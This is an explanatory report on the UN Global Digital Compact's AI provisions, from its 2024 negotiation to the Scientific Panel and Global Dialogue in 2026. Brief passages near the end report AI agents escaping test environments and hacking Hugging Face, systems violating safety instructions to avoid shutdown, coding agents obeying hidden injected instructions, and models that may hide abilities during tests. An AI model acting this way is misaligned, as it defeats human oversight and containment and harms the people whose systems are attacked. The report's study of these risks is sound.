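# The UN Global Digital Compact of 2024 and what it delivered on AI

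## What the compact is and how it was agreed

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* is an agreement among governments on how they will cooperate on digital technology, from internet access in poor countries to artificial intelligence (AI). The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a longer agreement, the Pact for the Future. Most of the compact concerns connectivity, online safety and data. On AI, governments made two promises specific enough for an outsider to check. They would establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), whose experts would assess the evidence on AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. They would also start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a meeting of governments, companies, civil society, academics and technical bodies.

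Governments put off almost every other decision about the Panel and the Dialogue. The compact doesn't set the Panel's size, its budget or how its members are chosen. Governments asked the president of the Assembly to appoint two ambassadors as co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to lead a second round of talks that could settle the terms. According to the verbatim record of the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), an official told delegates just before the adoption that UN staff could not yet estimate the cost of the Panel and the Dialogue because nobody had decided how they would work.

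### The aims on AI

The compact's five objectives are to close digital divides, to spread the benefits of the digital economy, to keep the online world open, safe and respectful of human rights, to govern data responsibly, and to improve the international governance of AI "for the benefit of humanity". The AI objective begins at paragraph 50, and its first six paragraphs set out aims. Governments wanted a balanced, inclusive and "risk-based" approach, with all countries represented fully and equally. In regulation, "risk-based" usually means stricter rules where the possible harm is greater. Governments pledged to respect international law, including human rights law, and to take account of the 2021 ethics recommendation from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. They also mentioned AI's effects on jobs and the environment.

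Paragraph 55 sets out four tasks for governments. They would study where AI is heading and promote scientific understanding of it. They would make their approaches to governance more compatible by sharing what works. They would help countries, especially developing ones, to build, use and govern AI systems. And they would promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight".

None of these tasks has a deadline or a measure. Governments were stricter with themselves elsewhere in the compact, for instance by setting a 2030 deadline for developing ways to finance internet access for the 2.6 billion people still without it. Paragraph 56, which contains the promises to create the Panel and the Dialogue, gives the AI objective some substance. The Panel serves the aim of scientific understanding, and the Dialogue serves the sharing of practice. For capacity-building, governments asked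 the Secretary-General to propose ways of raising voluntary funding. The compact provides no institution dedicated to accountability or human oversight.

The AI paragraphs place no duty on the companies that build AI systems. Elsewhere in the compact, under the objective on human rights and online safety, governments "call on" developers (UN language for a request) to build safeguards into the training of their models and to label or watermark AI-generated material.

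Paragraph 4 also makes a large exclusion by applying the compact only "in the non-military domain". The second revised draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 26 June, had no such limit in paragraph 4, and its paragraph 5 still listed international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, among the foundations of digital cooperation. Negotiators added the limit and dropped the reference to humanitarian law before September, and the two changes are probably connected. Governments addressed AI in weapons separately. Action 27 of the Pact for the Future deals with lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, and governments were already discussing these in the General Assembly and in a group of experts under a separate arms treaty.

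### What a resolution can and cannot do

The compact is one of two annexes to a General Assembly resolution, alongside a Declaration on Future Generations, and an annex has the same standing as the rest of the resolution. The UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), the draft that delegates had before them, has a single operative line, in which the Assembly adopts the Pact "and its annexes". A General Assembly resolution is a formal decision of the member states. When it concerns the UN's own affairs, such as the budget or the creation of a new UN body, it takes effect inside the organisation. When it concerns what governments do at home or towards each other, the UN Charter makes it only a recommendation, and a government that ignores it breaks no law.

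The compact is not a treaty. Governments do not sign or ratify it, and they agreed to carry it out while "respecting national policies and priorities". The Assembly could keep the promises of the Panel and the Dialogue by itself, because it has the power to create a panel and convene a yearly meeting, but it cannot make governments oversee AI developers or share computing power with poorer countries.

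Governments that disagreed on much else agreed that they had taken on no legal obligations. The UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024) records the American representative's statement, in the debate on 7 October 2024, that the Pact and its annexes neither create nor change rights or obligations under international law. Iran called the documents voluntary and not legally binding, and Venezuela called the Pact a mere political declaration. Russia had already described it, on the day of adoption, as "simply a declaration, and a very vague one at that".

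### Three years of preparation

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a digital compact in his 2021 report "Our Common Agenda", along with a Summit of the Future at which leaders could agree on it. In September 2022 the General Assembly decided in resolution 76/307 that the Summit's main document should be "agreed in advance by consensus through intergovernmental negotiations", wording that later caused trouble.

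In 2024, while the talks continued, the Assembly also adopted two resolutions solely on AI. Resolution 78/265 dealt with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and resolution 78/311 with international cooperation on building AI capacity. Both themes reappear in the compact, the first word for word, so by September delegations already knew a good part of its language on AI.

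The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, Anna-Karin Eneström and Chola Milambo, co-facilitated the talks on the compact. The United States supported the exercise in a written contribution, on the condition that the result be "appropriately scoped" and respect human rights. The co-facilitators wrote a draft, heard comments, and wrote another. Pakistan, speaking in October for sixteen states that included China, Egypt, Iran and Russia, told the UN General Assembly that delegations should have negotiated the Pact and its annexes line by line, and that this drafting method must not become a precedent. South Africa described the same talks as intensive and transparent, with a chance for everyone to speak.

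Towards the end, the co-facilitators used a silence procedure, in which a circulated text stands as agreed unless a delegation objects by a deadline. More than ten states objected to the compact, according to *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation. The outcome was still in doubt when the Summit opened. Guterres had brought three speeches, one for approval, one for rejection and one in case things were unclear, his spokesman said, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*.

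### The adoption on 22 September

Before the Assembly could act, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, said that, strictly speaking, there was nothing to adopt because delegations had not agreed the text in advance, as resolution 76/307 required. He asked for more negotiation and, failing that, introduced an amendment to the Pact and its annexes on behalf of Russia, Belarus and Nicaragua. The *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, an independent reporting service, also lists Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela as co-sponsors.

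The amendment would have added the principle that the UN does not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State" (United Nations, *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*). It would also have stressed that decisions at the UN belong to governments. In a news report of the same day, the United Nations (2024) described the amendment as playing down the role of civil society and the private sector, which would have fit poorly with a Dialogue meant to include both.

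The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, then moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Under the Assembly's rules, if such a motion passes, the Assembly drops the proposal without deciding on its merits. Mexico and Cameroon spoke for the motion, and Venezuela and Belarus spoke against it. It passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against it. The United States and India voted in favour, and China abstained.

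The 143 to 7 vote was on whether the Assembly would take up the amendment, though the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported it as a vote on the amendment itself. The Assembly adopted the Pact and the compact without a vote, after its president, Philémon Yang of Cameroon, asked whether he might take it that the Assembly decided to adopt the draft.

A text is adopted without a vote when no state insists on one. UN officials and many governments call this consensus, although some states may still disagree with the text. A state can let a text pass and afterwards "disassociate" itself from the whole or from particular paragraphs. This leaves the text unchanged but records that the state does not consider itself committed. In October, Nicaragua said that the Assembly had adopted the Pact without a vote, which in its view did not amount to consensus among all members.

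### Who stood apart, and where the United States stood

Two states distanced themselves from the compact in general terms. Argentina disassociated itself from the Pact and both annexes but promised to keep working for a better multilateral agenda. It does not appear in the recorded vote of 22 September. Russia announced the same day that it was distancing itself from the consensus on the Pact and the compact, according to TASS's *UNGA member countries adopt Pact for the Future, despite Russia's objection*. In October its delegate said that this applied "in particular on specific parts". One of his complaints, which bears on AI, was that he saw an attempt to put non-governmental organisations on a level with states in decisions about technology.

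Iran listed ten provisions of the compact that it could not accept, none of them in the AI section, though it also insisted that any mechanism for governing AI respect national sovereignty and give all member states an equal role. Other reservations that day either concerned the Pact or the Declaration on Future Generations, on matters such as migration and the law of the sea, or were too general to link to a specific paragraph. No delegation that spoke in the debate rejected the Panel or the Dialogue by name.

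The United States joined the consensus in the last months of the Biden administration. Its representative confirmed this to the UN General Assembly and said his government was proud to have supported the compact. On AI, he said that the UN should avoid duplicating work under way elsewhere and that nothing in the compact required a new UN office on artificial intelligence, an idea the United States did not support. Both remarks were about limiting the growth of the UN's role, and they left both of the compact's AI promises intact.

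### The Advisory Body and its case for a UN role

Alongside the negotiation, Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) for twelve months from 26 October 2023 to advise on how AI should be governed internationally. It had 39 members from 33 countries, drawn from government, business and civil society and chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They produced an interim report in under two months, consulted over 2,000 experts and other interested people in every region over the next five months, and then wrote the final report in under three months. Members served in a personal capacity, so their governments and employers were not responsible for the report. The final report represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every detail.

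The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024, the month of the Summit. It described a "global governance deficit", arguing that none of the hundreds of existing AI principles and declarations was truly global in reach and comprehensive in coverage. It said that many countries had no part in making them, that the initiatives risked splitting into incompatible regimes, and that commitments too rarely led to results.

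The evidence for the first of these complaints is a simple count. The members took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and those of the G20 group of large economies (both 2019);
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024);
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022) and a statement by ministers of the G7, seven large advanced economies (2023);
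- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024).

Seven countries were party to all seven initiatives: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. 118 countries were party to none, including 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group. All 29 states in the group of Western European and other states were party to at least one.

The seven countries that had joined every initiative in the sample are the members of the G7. Because the sample includes a G7 ministers' statement, no other country could have joined all seven initiatives, so this figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The figure of 118 countries that had joined none is stronger evidence, though it depends on leaving out regional initiatives and the UN's own instruments, including the UNESCO recommendation and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. Those omissions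 are reasonable when measuring who takes part in AI governance outside the UN, and the count is good evidence that well over half of the world's governments had joined none of the main efforts. It is weaker evidence that the UN would govern AI better. To support that claim, the members relied on the argument that only the UN could offer a forum inclusive enough, and on seven recommendations for what to build there.

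## Which of the expert recommendations the compact took up

The Advisory Body released its final report on 19 September 2024, three days before governments adopted the compact. The United Nations' press release of that day, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), lists the report's seven recommendations. All seven have some counterpart in the compact, though a few are faint. The compact's choice of verbs is the quickest guide to how firmly governments committed themselves.

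| Recommendation | Verb in the compact | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. International scientific panel | "commit" (paragraph 56a) | To establish the Panel, with no reports specified |
| 2. Twice-yearly policy dialogue | "commit" (56b) | To start the Dialogue, with no set frequency |
| 3. AI standards exchange | "call on" (58) | That standards bodies should collaborate |
| 4. Capacity development network | "encourage", "will leverage", "will promote" (60–62) | Partnerships and use of existing UN programmes, with no network |
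| 5. Global fund for AI | "request" (63) | That the Secretary-General should suggest voluntary financing options |
| 6. Global AI data framework | "request" (48) | A working group on data governance in general |
| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | "request" (72) | That the Secretary-General should propose an office for digital matters in general |

Most of this wording appears in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, a page where the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, reproduces the compact's later paragraphs. When governments "commit" to something or say they "will" do it, they make the promise themselves. When they "call on" or "encourage", they leave the task to others, who may ignore it. A "request" to the Secretary-General is a weak promise, since governments can reject whatever he brings them,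 but it is fairly effective as an instruction, because he answers to the member states and his staff usually deliver the document.

### The two commitments, minus the details

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a panel modelled partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose assessments inform the UN climate talks. It wanted the panel to produce an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on where AI could help with the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health and similar matters), and ad hoc reports whenever new risks emerged. In paragraph 56(a) of the compact, governments kept the panel and asked for balanced geographic representation, but did not mention any reports. They restored annual reports in August 2025, according to a UN statement on the General Assembly's decision.

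For the dialogue, the Advisory Body suggested two meetings a year, one focused more on opportunities and the other more on risks. Governments would lead part of each meeting, and companies and civil society would contribute to another part. Participants would share good practice, work towards compatible rules and discuss the panel's reports. They would also voluntarily report any significant AI incident that had "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond".

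Governments left AI incidents out of the compact. This was probably the most important omission from the first two recommendations, because a government can read another country's AI strategy but usually can't learn about its near misses unless somebody tells it. The idea has since come up elsewhere. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation's October account of that year's General Assembly, mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Guterres asked countries to be more transparent about serious incidents and near misses.

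### How the AI text changed from draft to draft

UN negotiators call the first text on the table a "zero draft". The compact's zero draft dates from April 2024, and on several points it was bolder than what governments adopted in September. The drafts that the United Nations circulated changed like this on the four points closest to the Advisory Body's proposals:

| | Zero draft (April) | Revision 1 (May) | Revision 2 (June) | Adopted text (September) |
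|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's reports | Every six months, with early warning where necessary | Reports at no set interval | Annual | None mentioned |
| Dialogue | Annual, for experts from inside and outside government | Annual "Contact Group" of government experts | Annual, for member states, with input from others | Governments and all relevant stakeholders, no set frequency |
| Fund | $100 million at launch in 2025 | $100 million at launch in 2025 | A fund, with no sum named | A request for financing options |
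| Digital office | Assembly to set one up | Request for a proposal | Commitment to a "lean office" | Request for a proposal |

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* says that successive revisions became vaguer in order to secure broad diplomatic consensus. This is true of the provisions on funding and timetables, and of the one on UNESCO's ethics recommendation. Governments would have committed to "adhere to" that recommendation in the zero draft, but in the adopted text they only take it into account.

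Negotiators also weakened the compact's provisions on safety. The zero draft included seats in the dialogue for government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, and made promoting safety standards developed through the AI safety summits part of the dialogue's role. Negotiators had removed both by June. Under revision 2, governments would still support "safety standards as well as risk management", but under the adopted paragraph 55(b) they support compatible approaches by sharing best practices.

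Other changes strengthened the text. Revision 2 added the promise of transparency, accountability and robust human oversight, and the requirement of geographic balance on the Panel. It also added the language on open AI models, open training data and affordable computing power, which matter most to countries that have little of their own. Revision 1 had moved companies and civil society to a supporting role in the Dialogue, but by September they were full participants again. Overall, negotiators gave up dates, sums and safety language, while developing countries and stakeholders gained firmer claims to take part.

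### Influence or parallel drafting

The compact took up two of the seven recommendations in the Advisory Body's final report, but governments did not select them from that report. It was published in September, five months after the compact's April draft had already included a panel, a dialogue, a fund and a digital office.

The Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023 is a more likely source. It listed functions that international AI governance should perform, beginning with a regular assessment of the "future directions and implications of AI". Nearly the same phrase appears in revision 1 of the compact and in paragraph 55(a) of the final text. The interim report also suggested expert assessments about every six months, the same interval as in the zero draft. UN officials and experts often read one another's papers, so shared phrases don't prove who copied whom, but the interim report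 came first and the match is close.

Governments also took up only some of the functions on the interim list. The last functions on it were monitoring risks, reporting incidents, coordinating emergency responses, and holding actors to agreed norms. The compact assigned none of these to the Panel or the Dialogue.

The negotiators may have had some influence on the experts. The Advisory Body had earlier suggested that the panel report every six months, but by September it was recommending an annual report, as in revision 2 of the compact. However, it asked for two dialogues a year, while every draft of the compact that specified a frequency had one.

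The final report had one visible effect on the compact. In paragraph 63, governments told the Secretary-General to consider the Advisory Body's recommendations on a global fund when he drew up financing options. This is the compact's only mention of the Advisory Body. All three drafts had included an actual fund, as the experts wanted, but did not cite the Advisory Body in their fund paragraphs. Governments added the citation when they replaced the fund with a request for options. It reads like a consolation for the fund's supporters, although it did keep the idea under consideration.

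### The office

Of the seven recommendations, the one taken up in paragraph 72 produced the quickest result. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly established the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies on 1 January 2025, a little over three months after adopting the compact. Amandeep Singh Gill heads it as Under-Secretary-General and Special Envoy.

The new office was easier to set up quickly because governments had asked for it to absorb the staff and budget of the Secretary-General's technology envoy. The Advisory Body wanted a light AI office, close to the Secretary-General, that would act as "glue" between its other six proposals. The new office has a wider brief, covering digital technology across the UN system. According to *United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, by the digital policy tracker Digital Watch, a key part of the office's work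 is following up the compact, including the decisions on AI. That is fairly close to what the experts wanted, provided the office's other work doesn't take too much attention away from AI.

### The fund

In July 2025, Guterres answered the request in paragraph 63 with *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). He sorted countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable connectivity, very few experts and usually no national AI strategy, while tier 4 countries train their own large models. In 2024, 59 per cent of member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

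Private investors expect poor returns in the bottom two tiers, so Guterres proposed a pooled fund that would concentrate on those tiers. He suggested starting with $1 billion to $3 billion, which he thought would be enough to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. This amount is ten to thirty times the figure in the first two drafts.

He also had to explain why anyone needed another fund when a summit on AI in Africa had just resolved to raise $60 billion. He answered that several recent announcements did not clearly identify the source of the money, and that most of the money was meant for particular countries or regions. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing.

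Governments and philanthropies would supply most of the capital, and "innovative" methods would supplement it. Large technology platforms might donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Donors might back bonds with their future pledges, as they have for vaccines, or creditors might cancel debts in exchange for spending on AI capacity.

The proposed donation rates for platforms are so small that raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions at the top rate and $10 trillion at the bottom rate. Guterres cited as inspiration the airline ticket charge that helps to fund Unitaid, a global health organisation. That charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, which is less than the upper figure he wants as an opening commitment. Passengers also have to pay the ticket charge, whereas a platform could stop donating at any time.

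In the UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9* marks the task in paragraph 63 as completed because Guterres submitted his report. This is correct, since governments had asked only for options, not money. In a February 2026 speech published by the United Nations, he set a target of $3 billion for the fund, less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), which mentions no pledges. The fund would have opened in 2025 under the zero draft, but in mid-2026 it was still a proposal.

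### The capacity network

The fourth recommendation has done better than its treatment in the compact suggests. GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* summarises it as a call for a network of centres that would give researchers and social entrepreneurs expertise, training data and computing power, along with online courses and fellowships. In the compact, governments encouraged partnerships and promised to use existing mechanisms but did not mention a network.

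Guterres revived the idea at the end of his financing report, inviting states to create centres and offer them to a UN-supported network. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) traces the network to the Advisory Body's recommendations and to an initiative by Saudi Arabia and Kenya at the General Assembly. The network was established in Geneva on 5 July 2026, with institutions from Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). By 17 July, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres.

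Governments left this recommendation out of the compact, but a report they had requested on a related subject helped turn it into an institution. How much it helps poorer countries will depend on what the centres share. Nominating a centre costs a government very little, much less than paying for computing time for others to use.

The "existing mechanisms" are also real, but they are poor evidence of the compact's effects. UNESCO's method for assessing how ready a country is to adopt and regulate AI has reached more than seventy countries, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing global digital cooperation and AI innovation across the UN system*. But UNESCO introduced it in 2022, two years before the compact.

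### Standards and data

The Advisory Body complained that technical standards for AI had multiplied suddenly and didn't fit together. It counted 3 AI standards from the main international bodies in 2018 and 117 by the middle of 2024. Terms as basic as fairness, safety and transparency had no agreed definitions. The standards exchange that the Advisory Body proposed would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and look for gaps, with companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel taking part.

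Paragraph 58 does not include the recommended standards exchange, but the standards bodies have moved some way towards one. In 2025, ITU and its two main counterparts, ISO and IEC, opened a shared database of AI standards and held an AI standards summit in Seoul. The database provides much of what the recommended register was meant to offer. It does less to resolve the dispute over what "fairness" means, and the compact's general call to collaborate makes nobody responsible for doing so.

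In its sixth recommendation, the Advisory Body called for common definitions and principles for AI training data, including where it comes from, and for a repository of data sets and models for development work. Governments negotiating the compact instead dealt with data issues of every kind, from privacy to cross-border flows. Revision 1 would have had them start talks immediately on an international framework, aiming for consensus by 2030. Revision 2 allowed them to wait until the Assembly session that opened in September 2026.

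The adopted paragraph 48 does not provide for such talks. Instead, governments asked the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development to create a working group on data governance, which is to report to the Assembly no later than that same session. The session runs until September 2027, so the deadline has not passed. Even a successful report would cover a broader question than the one the experts raised, and might include little about training data.

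### The agency the experts did not propose

The Advisory Body considered an international AI agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, but did not include it among its seven recommendations. The agency would have been something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

The members reasoned that large international institutions are hard to build, and they thought partnerships among existing bodies, coordinated by a small office, could close the gaps they had found. They wrote that even their policy dialogue did "not mean global governance of all aspects of AI".

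The experts said they would reconsider if the risks became more acute or more concentrated. They suggested several thresholds, including the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and any sign of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the systems of 2024. They also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to appear, and they looked to scientific assessment and policy dialogue to prevent a surprise. Member states would decide whether to start.

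The thresholds only work if somebody notices when one is near. The Advisory Body proposed ad hoc reports on new risks for this purpose, and the zero draft included early warnings, but governments adopted neither in the compact. The Advisory Body's members also didn't attach measurements to their thresholds, so two governments could disagree about whether the same event met one.

The Center on International Cooperation describes a September 2026 brief by the Panel about OpenAI agents that broke out of their testing environments in July and hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face. Their escape is evidence about how well AI systems can be contained, but it does not show that a system is impossible to contain. On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Michael Kratsios, the White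 House science adviser, said there that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Two months later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. His request goes beyond anything in the compact and comes close to what the Advisory Body had put off. In Xinhua's account, he did not say which institution would provide the oversight or whether it could compel anyone to comply.

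## What the Panel and the Dialogue have done so far

Governments took eleven months after adopting the compact to agree on how the Panel and the Dialogue would work. The ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica led the talks as co-facilitators. According to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, they opened consultations on 17 January 2025, took written submissions from organisations in February and issued a zero draft on 19 March. Member states went through that draft five times, and the co-facilitators then issued four revisions, the last on 17 July. The General Assembly adopted the final text, resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025.

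### The terms

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) sets the Panel's membership at 40 people, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so while they serve.

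The Panel's main duty is to write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. Its experts may give governments evidence relevant to a decision but may not recommend what to decide. Their mandate is to synthesise existing research, so they run no experiments. They may also write shorter thematic briefs when they see a need.

The Dialogue takes place once a year for up to two days, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN conference. Two co-chairs choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary that does not bind governments.

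Governments agreed to half as many meetings as the Advisory Body had proposed and left out the quarterly digests it had proposed, though the thematic briefs can serve much the same purpose as its proposed ad hoc risk reports. The resolution lists seven topics for the Dialogue, from safe and trustworthy AI to open-source software, but sharing information about AI incidents is still not one of them.

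Neither body has its own budget. The Secretary-General has to support both "within existing resources and mandates", which in practice means governments committed no new money. Any further funding depends on donations from governments, companies and foundations.

### What changed in the last three months of talks

The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, dated 4 June 2025, was looser than the text governments adopted. The fourth revision, issued six weeks later, was more ambitious in one respect.

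| | Revision 2 (June) | Revision 4 (July) | Resolution 79/325 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
| Limit on members | None | Two per affiliation | Two per affiliation or nationality |
| Governments' nominees | "Due consideration" | No mention | "Due consideration" |
| Updates to the Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |
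| Agreement on AI priorities | A chapter in the high-level review | A negotiated declaration | "Common understandings" after consultations |
| Future of both bodies | A review in the 2027–28 session | Assembly "may" decide in that session | Assembly "may" decide in that session |

The rule on conflicts of interest was a real gain because many leading AI experts work for or advise the companies whose products they would assess.

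The late changes to membership included a cap by nationality, which stops any country from filling the Panel with its own researchers and mostly affects the United States and China. But negotiators also restored the line about giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees, which gives states some influence over who sits on a panel that is supposed to be independent of them.

The biggest loss between revision 4 and the resolution was the declaration, a statement of priorities for AI governance. Governments would have negotiated it, and companies and civil society groups could also have endorsed it. Under the resolution, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will instead hold consultations to agree on "common understandings". The resolution doesn't define these, so they could be several pages of agreed text or a short list of headings. This still goes further than revision 2, which did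 not provide for a separate agreement.

### The appointment of the Panel

Guterres selected 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly took up his list on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against (Paraguay and the United States), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states cast no vote.

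Neither the compact nor resolution 79/325 had gone to a vote, so this was the first time states formally recorded their positions on the Panel. The count is a slightly imprecise measure of support for the Panel because delegations were voting on a list of names. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, while the United States objected to the Panel and the Dialogue themselves.

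The Panel's members come from 37 states (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). China, Germany and the United States have the maximum of two each. Eight members come from Africa, where most states had joined none of the initiatives that the Advisory Body examined. Members do not represent governments, so the two Americans serve even though the United States voted against the list. The Panel elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as its co-chairs.

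### How the Panel made its first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. It released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, five days before the Geneva Dialogue. Members did most of the work in about three months, meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The Assembly held a briefing on the Panel on 19 June, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

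The Panel's 40 members had three months to survey the whole field of AI, which is very little time. They affirmed a "broad consensus" on the result, though none had to endorse every point. Staff from the United Nations University helped with drafting and answered to the Panel on matters of substance.

The secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund for money and help in kind. It wrote that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them, which means that "existing resources" were not enough. The acknowledgement does not list the sums.

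### What the Panel found

Members sorted their findings into seven domains:

- AI science and its likely direction
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Panel described rapid and possibly accelerating progress in AI capabilities. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, they rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. More than a billion people were using conversational AI every week, but control over the technology was much more concentrated. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters,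 China had 15 per cent, and the rest of the world had 10 per cent.

The benefits members documented depended heavily on local conditions. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it prevented blindness because a care network already existed to treat those who needed it. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in mathematics practice by 48 per cent, but the students who relied on it did worse in a later assessment. A tutor that gave guided hints improved practice performance by 127 per cent and reduced the harm to later results.

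The risks in the report range from existing harms to ones that members considered possible. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. Hidden instructions caused widely used AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. In laboratories, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel concluded that nobody yet has reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

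Members could not say whether productivity gains on single tasks would add up to gains for whole economies, or how AI would affect employment. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment had fallen by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data showed effects near zero. Members also could not say how much AI raises the danger of a deliberately created pandemic. They counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI but found little evidence about which ones work.

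Panel members, citing the UN's trade and development body, wrote that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". This figure is probably the Advisory Body's count from 2024, which measured only membership of seven initiatives outside the UN.

### The evidence dilemma

The Panel described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. They need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but the technology moves so fast that the evidence may come too late to act on.

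Problems with testing limit how much it can help. Models score almost perfectly on a growing number of standard tests, so those tests can't show which of two very capable models is better. A model may also have memorised the answers during training. Some models can recognise a test and might hide dangerous abilities during it. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own products and decide which results officials see, except where the law requires disclosure.

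Members thought the dilemma was serious but not hopeless. They pointed to tests in which a model carries out realistic tasks, methods for inspecting what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release, including incident reports. Governments had left incident reporting out of the compact, but have now received it as scientific advice. The Panel can't go much further on its own, because resolution 79/325 gives it no power to demand data from a company.

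The Panel also had trouble staying "non-prescriptive". Its members wrote that AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision, are a change that "demands action", which is close to a recommendation. They also wrote that a UN-based platform was "one promising option" for continuous talks among developers, governments and scientists. That may be right, but a UN panel is not the most neutral judge of what the UN should host.

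### After the preliminary report

The July document seems to have met the requirement for a 2026 annual report, although the word "preliminary" suggests that a fuller version would follow. The Geneva programme, as given in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, says the Panel would present its "annual report". The next annual report is due in time for the May 2027 Dialogue. In the meantime, the Panel has turned to thematic briefs.

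The first of these was the brief on the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief's main finding is that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents. Panel members released an unedited version on 21 September, about two months after the events. That is fast for a UN body, and it shows how briefs could ease the evidence dilemma a little.

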